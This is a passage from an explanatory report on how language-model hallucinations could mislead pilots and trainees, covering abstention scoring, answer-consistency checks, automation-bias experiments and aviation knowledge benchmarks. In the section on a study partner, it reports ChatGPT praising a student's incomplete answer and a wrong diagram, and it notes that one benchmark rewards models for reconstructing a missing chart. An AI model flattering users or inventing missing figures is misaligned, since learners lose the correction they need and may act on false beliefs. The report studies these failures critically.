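The cautious version scores higher with any of these penalties. At a penalty of 9, answering everything scores lower than answering nothing. These scores don't show how the real model would behave under such a rule, because it was not given the option to decline. Penalties also make errors in the answer key more serious. Brooker and Hughes found two wrong answers in their key. At a penalty of 9, a model that answered those questions correctly would lose ten points on each instead of one.

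Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a general knowledge test, already subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its published rates imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick Claude Fable 5.1, even though it makes over four times as many errors as Gemini 4 Carbon.

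Models do not always act on a stated penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the scoring rule on SimpleQA. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a weaker response to the threshold in smaller open models. At a 75% threshold, telling 12 model versions to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. A developer who tests an aviation assistant only by counting its abstentions could wrongly conclude that it abstains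 at the right times.

Training may help models follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a way to do it. Moon's own attempt with one small model gave fragile results. At a threshold of 75%, which had not appeared in its training, the model answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words", as a pilot in a hurry might well do, raised this to at least 93%.

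### Comparing several answers

Software can put the same question to a model several times and measure how well the answers agree. Simple matching would count "30 minutes" and "half an hour" as different, so a measure called semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives it as

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

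where $p_i$ is the share of probability in group $i$. If all ten answers mean 45 minutes, the entropy is 0. If seven mean 45 and three mean 30, it is about 0.61. The system declines when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question can catch many errors about obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, judge whether its two answers were consistent, and abstain if they were not. For GPT-5 on SimpleQA, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%.

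Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works much less well when the model has settled on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its usual answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model gave a probability of at least 95%. In two open models, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. A measure of how the model spread its remaining probability over other words did somewhat better.

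For aviation, this suggests that checking whether answers agree might catch a guess about one airline's private fuel policy but miss a superseded rule that many web pages still repeat, such as the old British helicopter rule.

The closest aviation evidence comes from a drone-rules assistant built by Immordino and colleagues. They had it classify sample drone operations ten times each, for example by the regulatory route each would need. Its repeated classifications agreed with each other 91.7% of the time, but the majority answer was right only 81.8% of the time. For the regulatory route, the figures were 83.3% and 66.6%. These figures are rough indications at best, because the paper reports five operations and 66.6% isn't a possible score out of five.

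### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes less computation. Ding compared this method with agreement on 50 science questions, using a smaller version of GPT-4.1. The correlation with being right was 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.31 for agreement, but the sample was too small to separate the two. The software could extract a stated percentage for only 39 of the 50 questions.

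In Moon's tests, the models' stated confidence was almost always near the maximum, and their decisions to answer or decline were barely related to it. Moon then trained three copies of one model to state more realistic confidence levels. Two of them gave 29% for nearly every answer, which reduced their overconfidence but left users with no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. The same training worked better on another model, which learned to use 14 different confidence levels.

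An aviation assistant that displays "95% confident" beside a fuel figure needs test results showing that answers with that label are right about 95% of the time. Without those results, the number may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

### Checking the answer against its source

If the system has retrieved a document, a separate checker can compare the answer with it. *HalluScan* (2026) lists two kinds of checker. One is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and the other is a second language model used as a judge. Immordino and colleagues propose a checker that would match each sentence of an answer to a retrieved passage and flag or remove any sentence without support. They leave building it to future work, so there are no results yet.

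The checker has to test the conditions under which a number applies as well as the number itself, or it would approve the daytime fuel figure in an answer about night flying. Even a perfect checker would test only whether the source supports the answer, not whether the answer is true, so it would approve an accurate summary of a superseded rule.

A judge model from a second company can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. The tests at Turkish Aerospace Industries showed that AI judges can also reverse their own verdicts.

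### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use questions with known answers to set a limit on errors. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual guarantee, which is that the method produces a set of possible answers containing the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions and records the probability the model gave each right answer. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. If that is 0.20, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. For the night fuel reserve, the model might give 0.65 to 45 minutes, 0.30 to 30 minutes and 0.05 to 20 minutes. The system would keep both 45 and 30, so it should decline to answer or show both. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, it would keep only 45 and could answer.

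The 90% target applies to all questions, including those the system declines to answer. Suppose a system answers 50 of 100 questions, where it has narrowed the options to one, and declines the other 50, where two options remain. If all 50 pairs contain the right answer but only 40 of the 50 single answers are right, the method meets its target, yet a fifth of the answers users see are wrong. Some researchers therefore apply conformal methods directly to the decision to abstain, as in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026).

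The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. Moon tested a simpler cut-off that depends on the same assumption. When Moon set it using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than declining every question would have. A cut-off set on American textbook questions could fail in the same way on questions about British rules, or after a major amendment.

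*AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from China Southern Airlines, points to a related conformal technique as a way to produce outputs that could be certified. It says that aviation systems combining uncertainty estimates, evidence tracing and auditable explanations "remain rare".

### Would users abandon a cautious system?

One objection to abstention is that pilots will stop using a system that often declines to answer and switch to one that always answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar pressure on developers, since reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, which discourages adoption.

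The objection is persuasive when models are simply told they may abstain. In Moon's tests at the 75% threshold, models given the option to reply "I abstain" answered only 9% of questions. About 84% of those answers were right, but few pilots would pay for a tool that answers so few questions.

The case against declining is weaker when a system chooses well when to decline. With the consistency check, GPT-5 lost 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones. A system that declines to give a single figure can still be useful. For example, it can give the fuel reserves for both day and night when the pilot hasn't said when the flight leaves, or name the handbook section to read. A developer can also set a lower confidence threshold for study than for flight, so that students get more answers.

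If published tests penalised errors, flight schools and airlines could see the benefits of a cautious system. Individual pilots might still prefer a system that always answers. The studies described here measured models' answers and did not follow users, so they can't show how many pilots would switch to such a system.

### PilotGPT's "I don't know"

PilotGPT advertises that its model tells pilots when it isn't confident and alerts staff so that they can supply the missing information. In the company's example, a pilot asks how high a twin-engined Tecnam P2006T can fly on one engine at 3,000 pounds. The model replies that it has no reliable figure and refers the pilot to Section 5 of the handbook. This is a good way to decline because it gives the pilot a source to check instead of a guess.

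On the page describing the policy, the company gives no measurements to support it, such as accuracy, error or abstention rates, and doesn't explain how the software measures confidence. One favourable example can't show how often the model answers when it should have declined.

*RefusalBench* (2025) defines two useful rates. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that a system declines, and the missed refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers anyway. Testers could measure both for PilotGPT by asking it about figures that are in its library and figures they have deliberately removed. They would also need to report how many of its answers to the answerable questions were wrong.

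The company says it corrects errors through daily retraining, using answers that pilots have marked with a thumbs down. Its page quotes a Mooney owner who reported a wrong V-speed, one of an aircraft's reference speeds, and saw it fixed in the next training run. However, a pilot who believed the wrong speed would have had no reason to report it.

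## How a wrong answer could mislead a pilot or trainee

A false answer from a language model cannot endanger a flight by itself. Someone has to ask the question, believe the answer and act on it, and everyone else who might have caught the mistake has to miss it. The argument that hallucinations endanger flight therefore rests on five claims:

1. Pilots and trainees ask language models about rules and procedures.
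2. Some of the answers are wrong.
3. The person asking does not notice the error or check the answer.
4. The person acts on the false belief when it matters.
5. Instructors, examiners, checklists, other crew members and controllers do not catch it.

The chance that one question leads to an uncaught mistake is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, using made-up rates, that 5% of answers are wrong, users miss half of the errors, a tenth of the missed errors affect a flight, and a tenth of those get past other people and checklists. The result is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or one uncaught mistake for every 4,000 questions. Real rates would be hard to combine because each must apply to the errors left after the previous step. For example, an error plausible enough to fool a student is more likely than average to get past an instructor.

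### How many pilots and trainees ask

Adjekum, Waller and Keller (2024), in *An Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Ethical Use, Attitudes Towards Technology*, surveyed 271 students in American university aviation programmes between January and March 2024. During the semester, 44% had used chatbots sometimes and 6% at least half the time, while 34% had never used them. The rest did not answer. Of those who did, 59% had used chatbots. ChatGPT accounted for 82% of the chatbots that students named. The survey, now nearly three years old, covered academic work in general, including essays and plagiarism, so it does not measure how many students asked about rules such as those on fuel reserves.

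Since then, companies have started selling chatbots for this purpose. *Sporty's Pilot Training App Gets Smarter for 2026*, a promotional article in iPad Pilot News, describes ChatFAR, which explains any American flight regulation, and ChatDPE, which imitates an examiner's oral questions. Flight schools, including Sling Pilot Academy in California, are buying similar tools, according to AVweb's *Sling Pilot Academy Announces Rollout of Flight Training AI*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Developing AI Chatbot for Student Pilots* reports that the US Air Force has been developing its own.

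Students may not use the products on sale, or may ask them about things other than rules and procedures. In *Sporty's Learn to Fly 2026 updates*, Colbert tried the same company's AI flight instructor as a student pilot and asked how to improve her radio communication from home. In a reader poll, AVweb's *Last Week's Poll Results*, most respondents said they would not use AI for any of their flight training, although many were open to it for ground school. Readers chose whether to respond, so the poll may not represent pilots in general.

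None of these surveys covers questions asked in flight. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counts more than a dozen companies working on AI-related products for cockpits, which suggests that in-flight use will grow. For now, there is reasonable evidence that trainees study with chatbots but very little on whether pilots consult them in the air.

### Twenty questions at 95% accuracy

No model in Brooker and Hughes' test of aviation knowledge reached 95%, but even a model that did would probably mislead a regular user at some point. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 questions is

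$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The student should expect one wrong answer on average. There is a 36% chance of none, a 38% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.

Real answers are not independent, so a student who asks about the same rule in 20 different ways may get the same wrong figure every time. In the extreme case, where all 20 answers are right or wrong together, the chance of at least one error is 5%. Uneven accuracy makes an error more likely. If a model is 99% accurate on 18 common questions and 59% accurate on two obscure ones, its average is still 95%, but the chance of at least one error rises to 71%.

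The 64% figure also counts a misspelt form title the same as a wrong glide speed, and it includes errors that the student spots immediately.

A single good result is weak evidence against this kind of estimate. In February 2025 the flight instructor Philip Greenspun took a refresher course to keep his instructor's privileges, answered its multiple-choice quiz, and then gave the questions to ChatGPT. *ChatGPT renews its Flight Instructor certificate* reports that the model agreed completely with him and with the school's answers. He wondered whether it was time to eliminate ground instruction by humans. But a model with 95% accuracy would get every question right on 36% of 20-question quizzes. Greenspun would also have noticed a disagreement because he had answered the questions himself first, while a student usually asks because they don't know the answer and so could miss an error.

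### Do people check what a machine tells them?

In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of chatbot users said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, and 19% said this happened quite often or very often. The survey could not count the errors that users didn't notice, which are the ones that could mislead a pilot or trainee.

Researchers can count how often faulty automation misleads people in experiments, because they plant the errors themselves. Much of this work dates from the 1990s and concerns warning systems and other cockpit automation. Psychologists call the problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for other information. It leads people to miss events that the system doesn't flag and to follow instructions that their instruments contradict.

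*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The report also gives accuracy on these events as 65% with the aid and 97% without it, though 2.44 misses out of six would be 59% accuracy.

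The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. Following them is closer to believing a chatbot's false procedure, but these students had the correct information on the same screen, while someone checking a chatbot's answer first has to find the regulation or handbook page.

Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. In a simulator trial described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false warning message. Yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This mismatch between what the pilots said and what they did is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask pilots whether they would verify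 a chatbot's advice. In a separate study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

#### A plausible airport with a hidden problem

A more recent experiment tested advice that seemed reasonable at first sight. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A320 with one of four versions of a tool for choosing a diversion airport. One version recommended up to three airports, another only highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, a third did both, and the last displayed the data without AI support.

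In the final scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. The tool did not account for the other flights to Hamburg that would also need somewhere to land. In the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover had filled up. Four other pilots who discussed the scenario beforehand had raised this problem without prompting.

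The recommendations seem to have influenced which airports pilots considered. Five of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations considered the airports at the top of the tool's list. One of the eight pilots without AI support, whose list put the closest airports first, considered those airports. These counts come from what pilots said while thinking aloud, and with groups this small the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The researchers told any pilot who asked that the airline would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so Hanover was not a plainly wrong choice. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a language model.

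All eight pilots who saw only recommendations also considered airports they had picked out independently of the tool's ranking, but two of them were not satisfied with any of those and chose a recommended airport instead. A pilot can therefore look at alternatives and still choose the machine's suggestion. This is a risk when a plausible answer leaves out one consideration, such as when it gives the right fuel rule but omits the words "by day".

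#### Responsibility and checking

US law gives pilots a strong reason to check a chatbot's answers. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command, including a student flying solo, is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. A false answer does not transfer that responsibility to the company that made the chatbot, so a pilot who takes off at night with too little fuel has broken 14 CFR 91.151 even if the fuel figure came from a chatbot.

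It is less clear that responsibility changes behaviour. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly scenarios in which they could make errors with automation. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, in a later analysis of the same data, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. These pilots may simply be more careful people, so the finding does not show that a sense of accountability can be taught. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming cues that had not been there. A pilot who acts on a chatbot's answer could likewise misremember checking it against the handbook.

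### A study partner that praises incomplete answers

Students normally discover gaps in their knowledge when someone questions them. A chatbot can question them too, but it may accept a weak answer. *Evaluating Generative AI-Assisted Studying in an Undergraduate Aeronautics Course* (Coder, Coder and Maughmer, 2026) examined this at Pennsylvania State University. The first author, who has a background in chemistry and education but no training in aerospace engineering, played a student who had missed two weeks of class. She uploaded the instructor's notes to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and studied for a quiz over about 175 exchanges. The material covered airfoils (the cross-sections of wings) and the theory that predicts their lift. Her two co-authors, who teach aerodynamics, helped assess the answers.

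The team found four recurring problems. ChatGPT seldom offered diagrams, and those it drew on request were often wrong. It discouraged the learner from working through derivations, telling her that undergraduates "are not tested on deriving them in this unit". It praised incomplete answers, and its practice questions were too simple or imprecise. For one question, the learner had to say whether a symmetric or a cambered (curved) airfoil produces more lift at the same angle to the air. The question did not specify which way the cambered airfoil curved, and curving it the other way reverses the effect.

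In one exchange, ChatGPT asked why a smooth, laminar layer of air separates from a wing earlier than a turbulent one. The learner replied that the layer "hates being slowed down" and separates once it cannot stay attached. Her answer left out the comparison with turbulent air, which was the point of the question. ChatGPT replied "Exactly", supplied the missing explanation, and told her that her intuition was completely correct. An attentive student could still have learned the full answer, but the praise gave the learner no sign that she had missed anything, and ChatGPT did not ask her to try again.

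In another exchange, ChatGPT drew an inaccurate diagram and told the learner that if it felt like "the whole story in one picture", she was exactly where she should be. Such reassurance supports the claim that users don't check answers, because students who believe they understand a rule have little reason to open the regulation.

The study provides only limited evidence about pilots. It involved one person, a researcher, in an engineering course, and it did not measure how much she learned or compare ChatGPT with a textbook or a human tutor. Coder and colleagues suggest that real students would be less critical than she was. That is plausible, but a real student would also have had classmates and eventually a quiz result, which might have helped reveal mistakes.

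### The Test Pilot School trial

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School used a Learjet 25 to test Stanford's retrieval assistant for emergencies. Beach describes in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* how 24 pilots from the school flew two specially designed scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it. The team wanted to measure how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decision-making and diagnosis of hard-to-interpret system failures.

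Having the same pilots fly with and without the assistant is a good design because it reduces the effect of differences in skill. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, said the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Such observations could provide much of the missing evidence on checking. But the team was still analysing the results when Stanford published its account, and searches found no later paper.

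Even favourable results might not settle whether pilots catch false answers, because the researchers worked to reduce hallucinations before the trial. That is sensible in a real aircraft, but it leaves fewer errors for pilots to detect. A simulator experiment could mix false answers with true ones and count how many of the false ones the pilots followed.

### Who else might catch the error

A trainee has to satisfy an instructor and then an examiner. Redbird's *The State of Flight Training* (2026), a survey with 1,180 responses, mostly from the United States, asked about first attempts at the practical test for a pilot certificate or rating. The average pass rate ranged from 70% to 86%, depending on whether schools, independent instructors or examiners reported it. Examiners therefore fail a substantial minority of applicants on the first attempt, though an applicant can fail for poor flying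 alone. A pass does not mean that the examiner tested every rule, so an applicant can pass while holding a false belief about fuel.

Nearly three quarters of the trainees in Redbird's survey had more than one main instructor in 2025. A new instructor may spot a misunderstanding that the last one missed, or may assume that the last one already covered the subject.

These checks become weaker if the people doing them consult the same tools. The FAA Safety Team (FAASTeam), which educates pilots, listed a session for instructors called *Hiring AI as Your Virtual Assistant* (2026). Its suggested uses for AI include verifying that a student has met FAA training requirements. If a student learns a rule from a chatbot, rehearses with a simulated examiner and then flies with an instructor who used AI to prepare the lesson, the same error could pass through all three apparent checks. The FAASTeam recognises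 the risk. Its description of another session, *Using AI in Your Flight Training* (2026), lists accuracy and overreliance among the topics and calls for instructors to maintain oversight.

In the air, a second crew member may help less than one would expect. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. They followed an average of 3.25 of six false instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference. Telling them that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference either, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Students who were taught about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training.

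The experiment probably underestimates how much a real co-pilot helps. The students in that role also had to work on 75 multiplication problems, and only their partners could press the buttons. Airline crews, by contrast, train to challenge each other and to read checklists aloud. Still, Skitka reports that the bias persisted in a companion study with two-pilot crews.

### A student learns the wrong fuel reserve

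A student might ask how much reserve fuel an aeroplane needs on a visual flight in the United States, and the model might answer "30 minutes". That figure applies only by day. The model could easily omit this condition if the question doesn't mention night, and a student who checks 91.151 in a hurry may miss it too.

The false belief then has to affect a flight, which happens less often than it may seem. An aeroplane with 40 usable gallons that burns eight an hour can fly for five hours on full tanks. At night, it can legally begin a flight of up to 4 hours 15 minutes, but the student would put the limit at 4 hours 30 minutes. With full tanks, the error changes the decision only for flights planned to last between those two times, and few training flights are nearly that long.

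The error matters more when a pilot loads only the required fuel, perhaps to save weight with passengers aboard. For a two-hour night flight, the student would load 20 gallons instead of 22. If the flight goes to plan, the plane lands with half an hour of fuel left and nobody notices the error. If headwinds and a diversion add 35 minutes, the plane runs out of fuel before landing, whereas with 22 gallons it would have landed with ten minutes of fuel left.

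Training is the most likely time for someone to correct a false belief about the fuel reserve. American trainees fly at night with an instructor before they qualify as private pilots, and planning such a flight is a natural time to discuss the reserve. The examiner may also catch the error during the practical test. After that, it is harder to catch, because a private pilot flying alone does not have to show anyone the fuel calculation, and a controller has no reason to ask about it until the pilot reports a problem.

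### A pilot asks about an electrical failure

Suppose a pilot is flying a small piston aeroplane alone at night when the alternator, which generates its electricity, stops working. The battery is still powering the lights and radios. The pilot asks an assistant on a tablet what to do about an electrical failure.

Handbooks for such aircraft usually have separate procedures for a failed alternator and an electrical fire. If the alternator fails, the pilot typically tries to restore it and switches off nonessential equipment to make the battery last longer. In a fire, an early step is often to turn off the master switch, which cuts power to almost everything. If the model gives the fire procedure for a failed alternator, a pilot who follows it loses the lights and radios unnecessarily. In many older designs the engine would keep running because it generates its own ignition current, but some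 newer engines need electrical power to run.

In an emergency, a pilot may well not ask a language model at all. Pilots train to keep control of the aircraft and then use the checklist, and typing a question takes a free hand and probably a data connection. But a pilot who has bought an assistant for emergencies, or has grown used to asking it questions on the ground, is more likely to ask.

A pilot who asks the assistant for help could realistically get a wrong answer. *AeroCopilotBench* identified problems in simulated emergencies that included omitted steps and actions based on general knowledge when the particular aircraft required something else. The pilot could check the answer against the handbook, but once they had found the right page, they would no longer need the assistant. A pilot flying alone has no colleague to object to the error, and if the radio is turned off, a controller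 can't object either.

When the cockpit goes dark, the pilot has an obvious sign that something is wrong and may still be able to turn the master switch back on. If the wrong instruction had a less visible effect, such as leaving a heavy electrical load switched on, the pilot would get no such warning until the battery ran down.

A student could easily pick up the fuel error, but would go through months of lessons and tests before it could do harm. The electrical error could take effect within seconds, but only if a pilot made the unusual decision to consult a chatbot in an emergency. Better training of students would therefore do much more about the fuel error than the electrical one, for which the remedy is to keep the aircraft's own checklist within reach and use it first.

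### Reported incidents

A news search found no accident or incident linked to a chatbot's answer. The search did not cover accident investigation reports or the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and others can confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA, so cases could exist there.

An absence of news reports about accidents linked to chatbots would be weak evidence of safety. An investigator who finds that a pilot took off with too little fuel may never learn where the pilot got the wrong figure, which might have been a chatbot conversation a year earlier on a personal phone. A wrong answer given in flight would be easier to trace if investigators recovered the tablet. The lack of known cases does count against any claim that chatbots are already causing obvious, frequent accidents.

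### Books, forums and instructors are also wrong

A chatbot's effect on safety depends on whether it leads to more errors than the sources a student might otherwise use. Textbooks go out of date, strangers on forums repeat old rules, and instructors misremember, so comparing chatbots with perfect sources can make them seem more dangerous than they are. The studies described here do not compare a chatbot's error rate with an instructor's.

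In Skitka's first experiment, the aid led students into errors they would not otherwise have made, yet across all 100 events those who had it averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those without it. In aviation, an aid that reduces the number of mistakes may still be worse than none if the mistakes it introduces are more serious, for example if a pilot gets several weather abbreviations right but follows one false emergency step.

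Chatbots can also make checking easier. According to iPad Pilot News, Sporty's AI instructor links its answers to FAA handbooks and regulations. A pilot who would never have searched 14 CFR for the night fuel reserve might follow a link to 91.151 and read the right rule, even if the chatbot's answer was wrong. This only helps if people open the links, and a link can also make an answer look so well supported that they don't bother.

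Instructors can correct a textbook's errors more easily than a chatbot's. Coder and colleagues point out that with a shared textbook, instructors know what their students have read. If the book gives the wrong night fuel reserve, the whole class makes the same mistake, and an instructor who notices it once can warn everyone. A chatbot may give the wrong figure to one student and the right one to the next, so the instructor has to find each student's error separately. Flight schools could reduce this problem by having students bring their chatbot answers to lessons and check them against the rules together.

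## Tests of aviation knowledge

Researchers estimate how often language models get aviation facts wrong by giving them fixed sets of questions with known answers. A score of 90% on such a test is an average over many subjects, so a model could earn it and still give the wrong fuel reserve for a night flight every time. The score also depends on whether the model has to produce an answer or choose one from a list.

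### Choosing an answer and producing one

Most tests of aviation knowledge are multiple choice, which makes marking quick and consistent. But listing possible answers also makes a question easier, and a student who asks a chatbot about fuel reserves doesn't supply such a list.

A model can guess, for instance. If it knows the answer to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

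$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{4}.$$

A score of 82.7%, the highest on the Pre-Flight test, then corresponds to knowing about 77% of the answers.

A model can also rule options out. Brooker and Hughes published a sample question from Pre-Flight that asks how alcohol affects the body. One wrong option is that it has little effect if the drinker follows each ounce with an ounce of black coffee, which most people could reject without having studied aviation. A harder sample question gives the arrivals and departures at four aircraft stands and asks in what order to clear them of snow, at 20 minutes a stand. One wrong option starts with a stand where an aircraft is still parked, and another gives a total of 5 hours 5 minutes for work that takes 80 minutes. A model can reject both without working out a schedule, which leaves only the right order and "no suitable option".

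Multiple-choice questions also hide errors that a written answer would reveal. A model that picks "45 minutes" from a list might cite a section that doesn't exist or omit "at night" when writing its own answer. Multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate how well a model answers without options to choose from.

Questions with several correct options are harder to guess. Four options allow 15 possible combinations, so a blind guess succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 25% when only one option is correct. *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used questions of this kind and found the models' knowledge weak.

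### Pre-Flight

Brooker, Hughes and a small group of aviation practitioners wrote the 300 multiple-choice questions in Pre-Flight from airport ground operations manuals, ICAO Annexes, 14 CFR and general aviation material. Ground operations account for 152 questions, ICAO rules for 85 and American rules for 51. The other 12 cover trivia and complex scenarios, too few to support conclusions about either category. Each model answers every question once, without documents or special instructions, and software checks its choices against the answer key.

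The results of 29 June 2026 cover 44 models. Thirteen of the older ones have scores from an earlier version of the questions. The table shows a selection, with 95% intervals calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 78.4–87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 80.3% | 75.8–84.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.0% | 74.4–83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 74.4–83.6% |
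| Qwen3.5 122B, compressed and run locally | 77.3% | 72.6–82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 58.6–69.4% |
| ALLaM 2 7B | 25.3% | 20.4–30.3% |
| Aviation professionals (informal quiz) | about 95% | not known |

The interval for a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

GPT-5.5 answered 248 of 300 questions correctly, or 82.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.3 points. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were chosen from all those that could have been asked. GPT-5's interval overlaps most of it, so the test doesn't establish which model answers aviation questions more accurately in general.

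Overlapping intervals are a crude check, because both models answered the same questions. A better method looks only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. GPT-5.5 made 52 errors and GPT-5 made 59. By the usual 5% standard, that seven-question lead would be evidence of a real difference only if there were nine or fewer such questions. GPT-5 would then have to have missed at least 51 of the 52 questions that GPT-5.5 missed, which is possible but unlikely.

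The same model's score can also change by seven questions when it is tested again. Llama 3.1 8B answered 167 questions correctly in March 2025 and 174 in the June 2026 table. The questions had been revised in between, and the model may have run on different software, but neither change would have increased its knowledge of aviation.

The best score has risen slowly, from 74.7% in Brooker and Hughes' results of March 2025 to 82.7% for GPT-5.5. A search found no results later than June 2026. The table does not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, so the best current models may score well above 82.7%.

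#### American rules and faulty questions

Brooker and Hughes also calculated the average failure rate for each kind of question across the 31 models tested on the current version. It was 53.0% for questions on American rules, 23.5% for ICAO rules and 22.7% for ground operations.

The answer key for the American questions was wrong on two of them. Almost all the models gave the same answer to each, the regulation supported that answer, and Brooker and Hughes corrected the key. One question asked for the definition of "operational control", which is authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. The other asked who must brief the captain on weather and on irregularities in facilities, which is the dispatcher's job. Brooker and Hughes suspect similar errors in a few other questions, including one on the difference between a clearway and a stopway, two kinds of area beyond the end of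 a runway.

Four more American questions refer to figures in an FAA testing supplement that the text-only test doesn't include. Brooker and Hughes keep them on purpose, as very hard questions that a model can answer only by inferring and reconstructing the figure. A model that makes up a chart and happens to choose the right option therefore gets full marks on Pre-Flight. This is a strange thing to reward in aviation, where an assistant should tell a pilot who forgets to attach a performance chart that it is missing.

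The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much these faults affect the failure rate. A 53% failure rate on 51 questions is about 27 failures per model. All 31 models failed eight American questions, and dropping those leaves 19 failures on 43 questions, or 44%. Also dropping the four questions with missing figures leaves about 15 failures on 39 questions, or 39%.

That is still well above the 23.5% for ICAO rules, even though the calculation discards the hardest American questions, including any sound ones, and keeps all the ICAO ones. Faulty questions therefore explain at most about half of the gap. The rest appears to be a real weakness on the rules that bind pilots in the United States.

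Brooker and Hughes classed 60.3% of the questions as requiring some reasoning. Models failed 30.1% of these, compared with 25.9% of the questions that needed only recall. Brooker and Hughes conclude that the difficulty is concentrated in questions that take several steps, but this gap of about four points is much smaller than the gap of nearly 30 points between American and ICAO questions. Missing knowledge therefore looks like the larger problem, and retrieval could reduce it.

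#### Where to put the safety cones

All 31 models also got one of the ground operations questions wrong, and in this case the answer key was correct. Ground crews put cones around a parked aircraft to keep vehicles away. The question was which cone placement is mandatory on arrival. The source manual requires a cone under the tail, while wingtip cones depend on the recommendations of IATA, the airlines' trade association, or on each airline's requirements. Nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip.

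Brooker and Hughes point out that the models' answer reflects common practice on the ramp and isn't a fabrication. But it misstates what the manual requires, and someone following it would have placed two sensible cones and left out the compulsory one. A glide speed that suits most small aeroplanes but not the pilot's own is wrong in the same way. A model also cannot determine which airport's manual applies unless the question or a retrieved document identifies it.

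The question also shows the limits of using agreement among models to find errors in an answer key, a method that Brooker and Hughes recommend. The models agreed about as strongly when they were wrong about the cones as when they were right about operational control. Agreement can identify questions worth checking, but a person still has to read the source.

### ALUE's reports and radio messages

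ALUE, the benchmark from MITRE and the FAA, covers a wider range of language tasks and focuses less on rules. MITRE's *ALUE* describes tasks in which models classify hazards, find aircraft registrations and runways in text, judge sentiment and label the parts of air traffic control messages. The extraction tasks, like AviationGPT's runway test, don't require the model to know any rules. The framework also supports summaries, retrieval and multiple-choice questions, such as those in an aviation knowledge exam.

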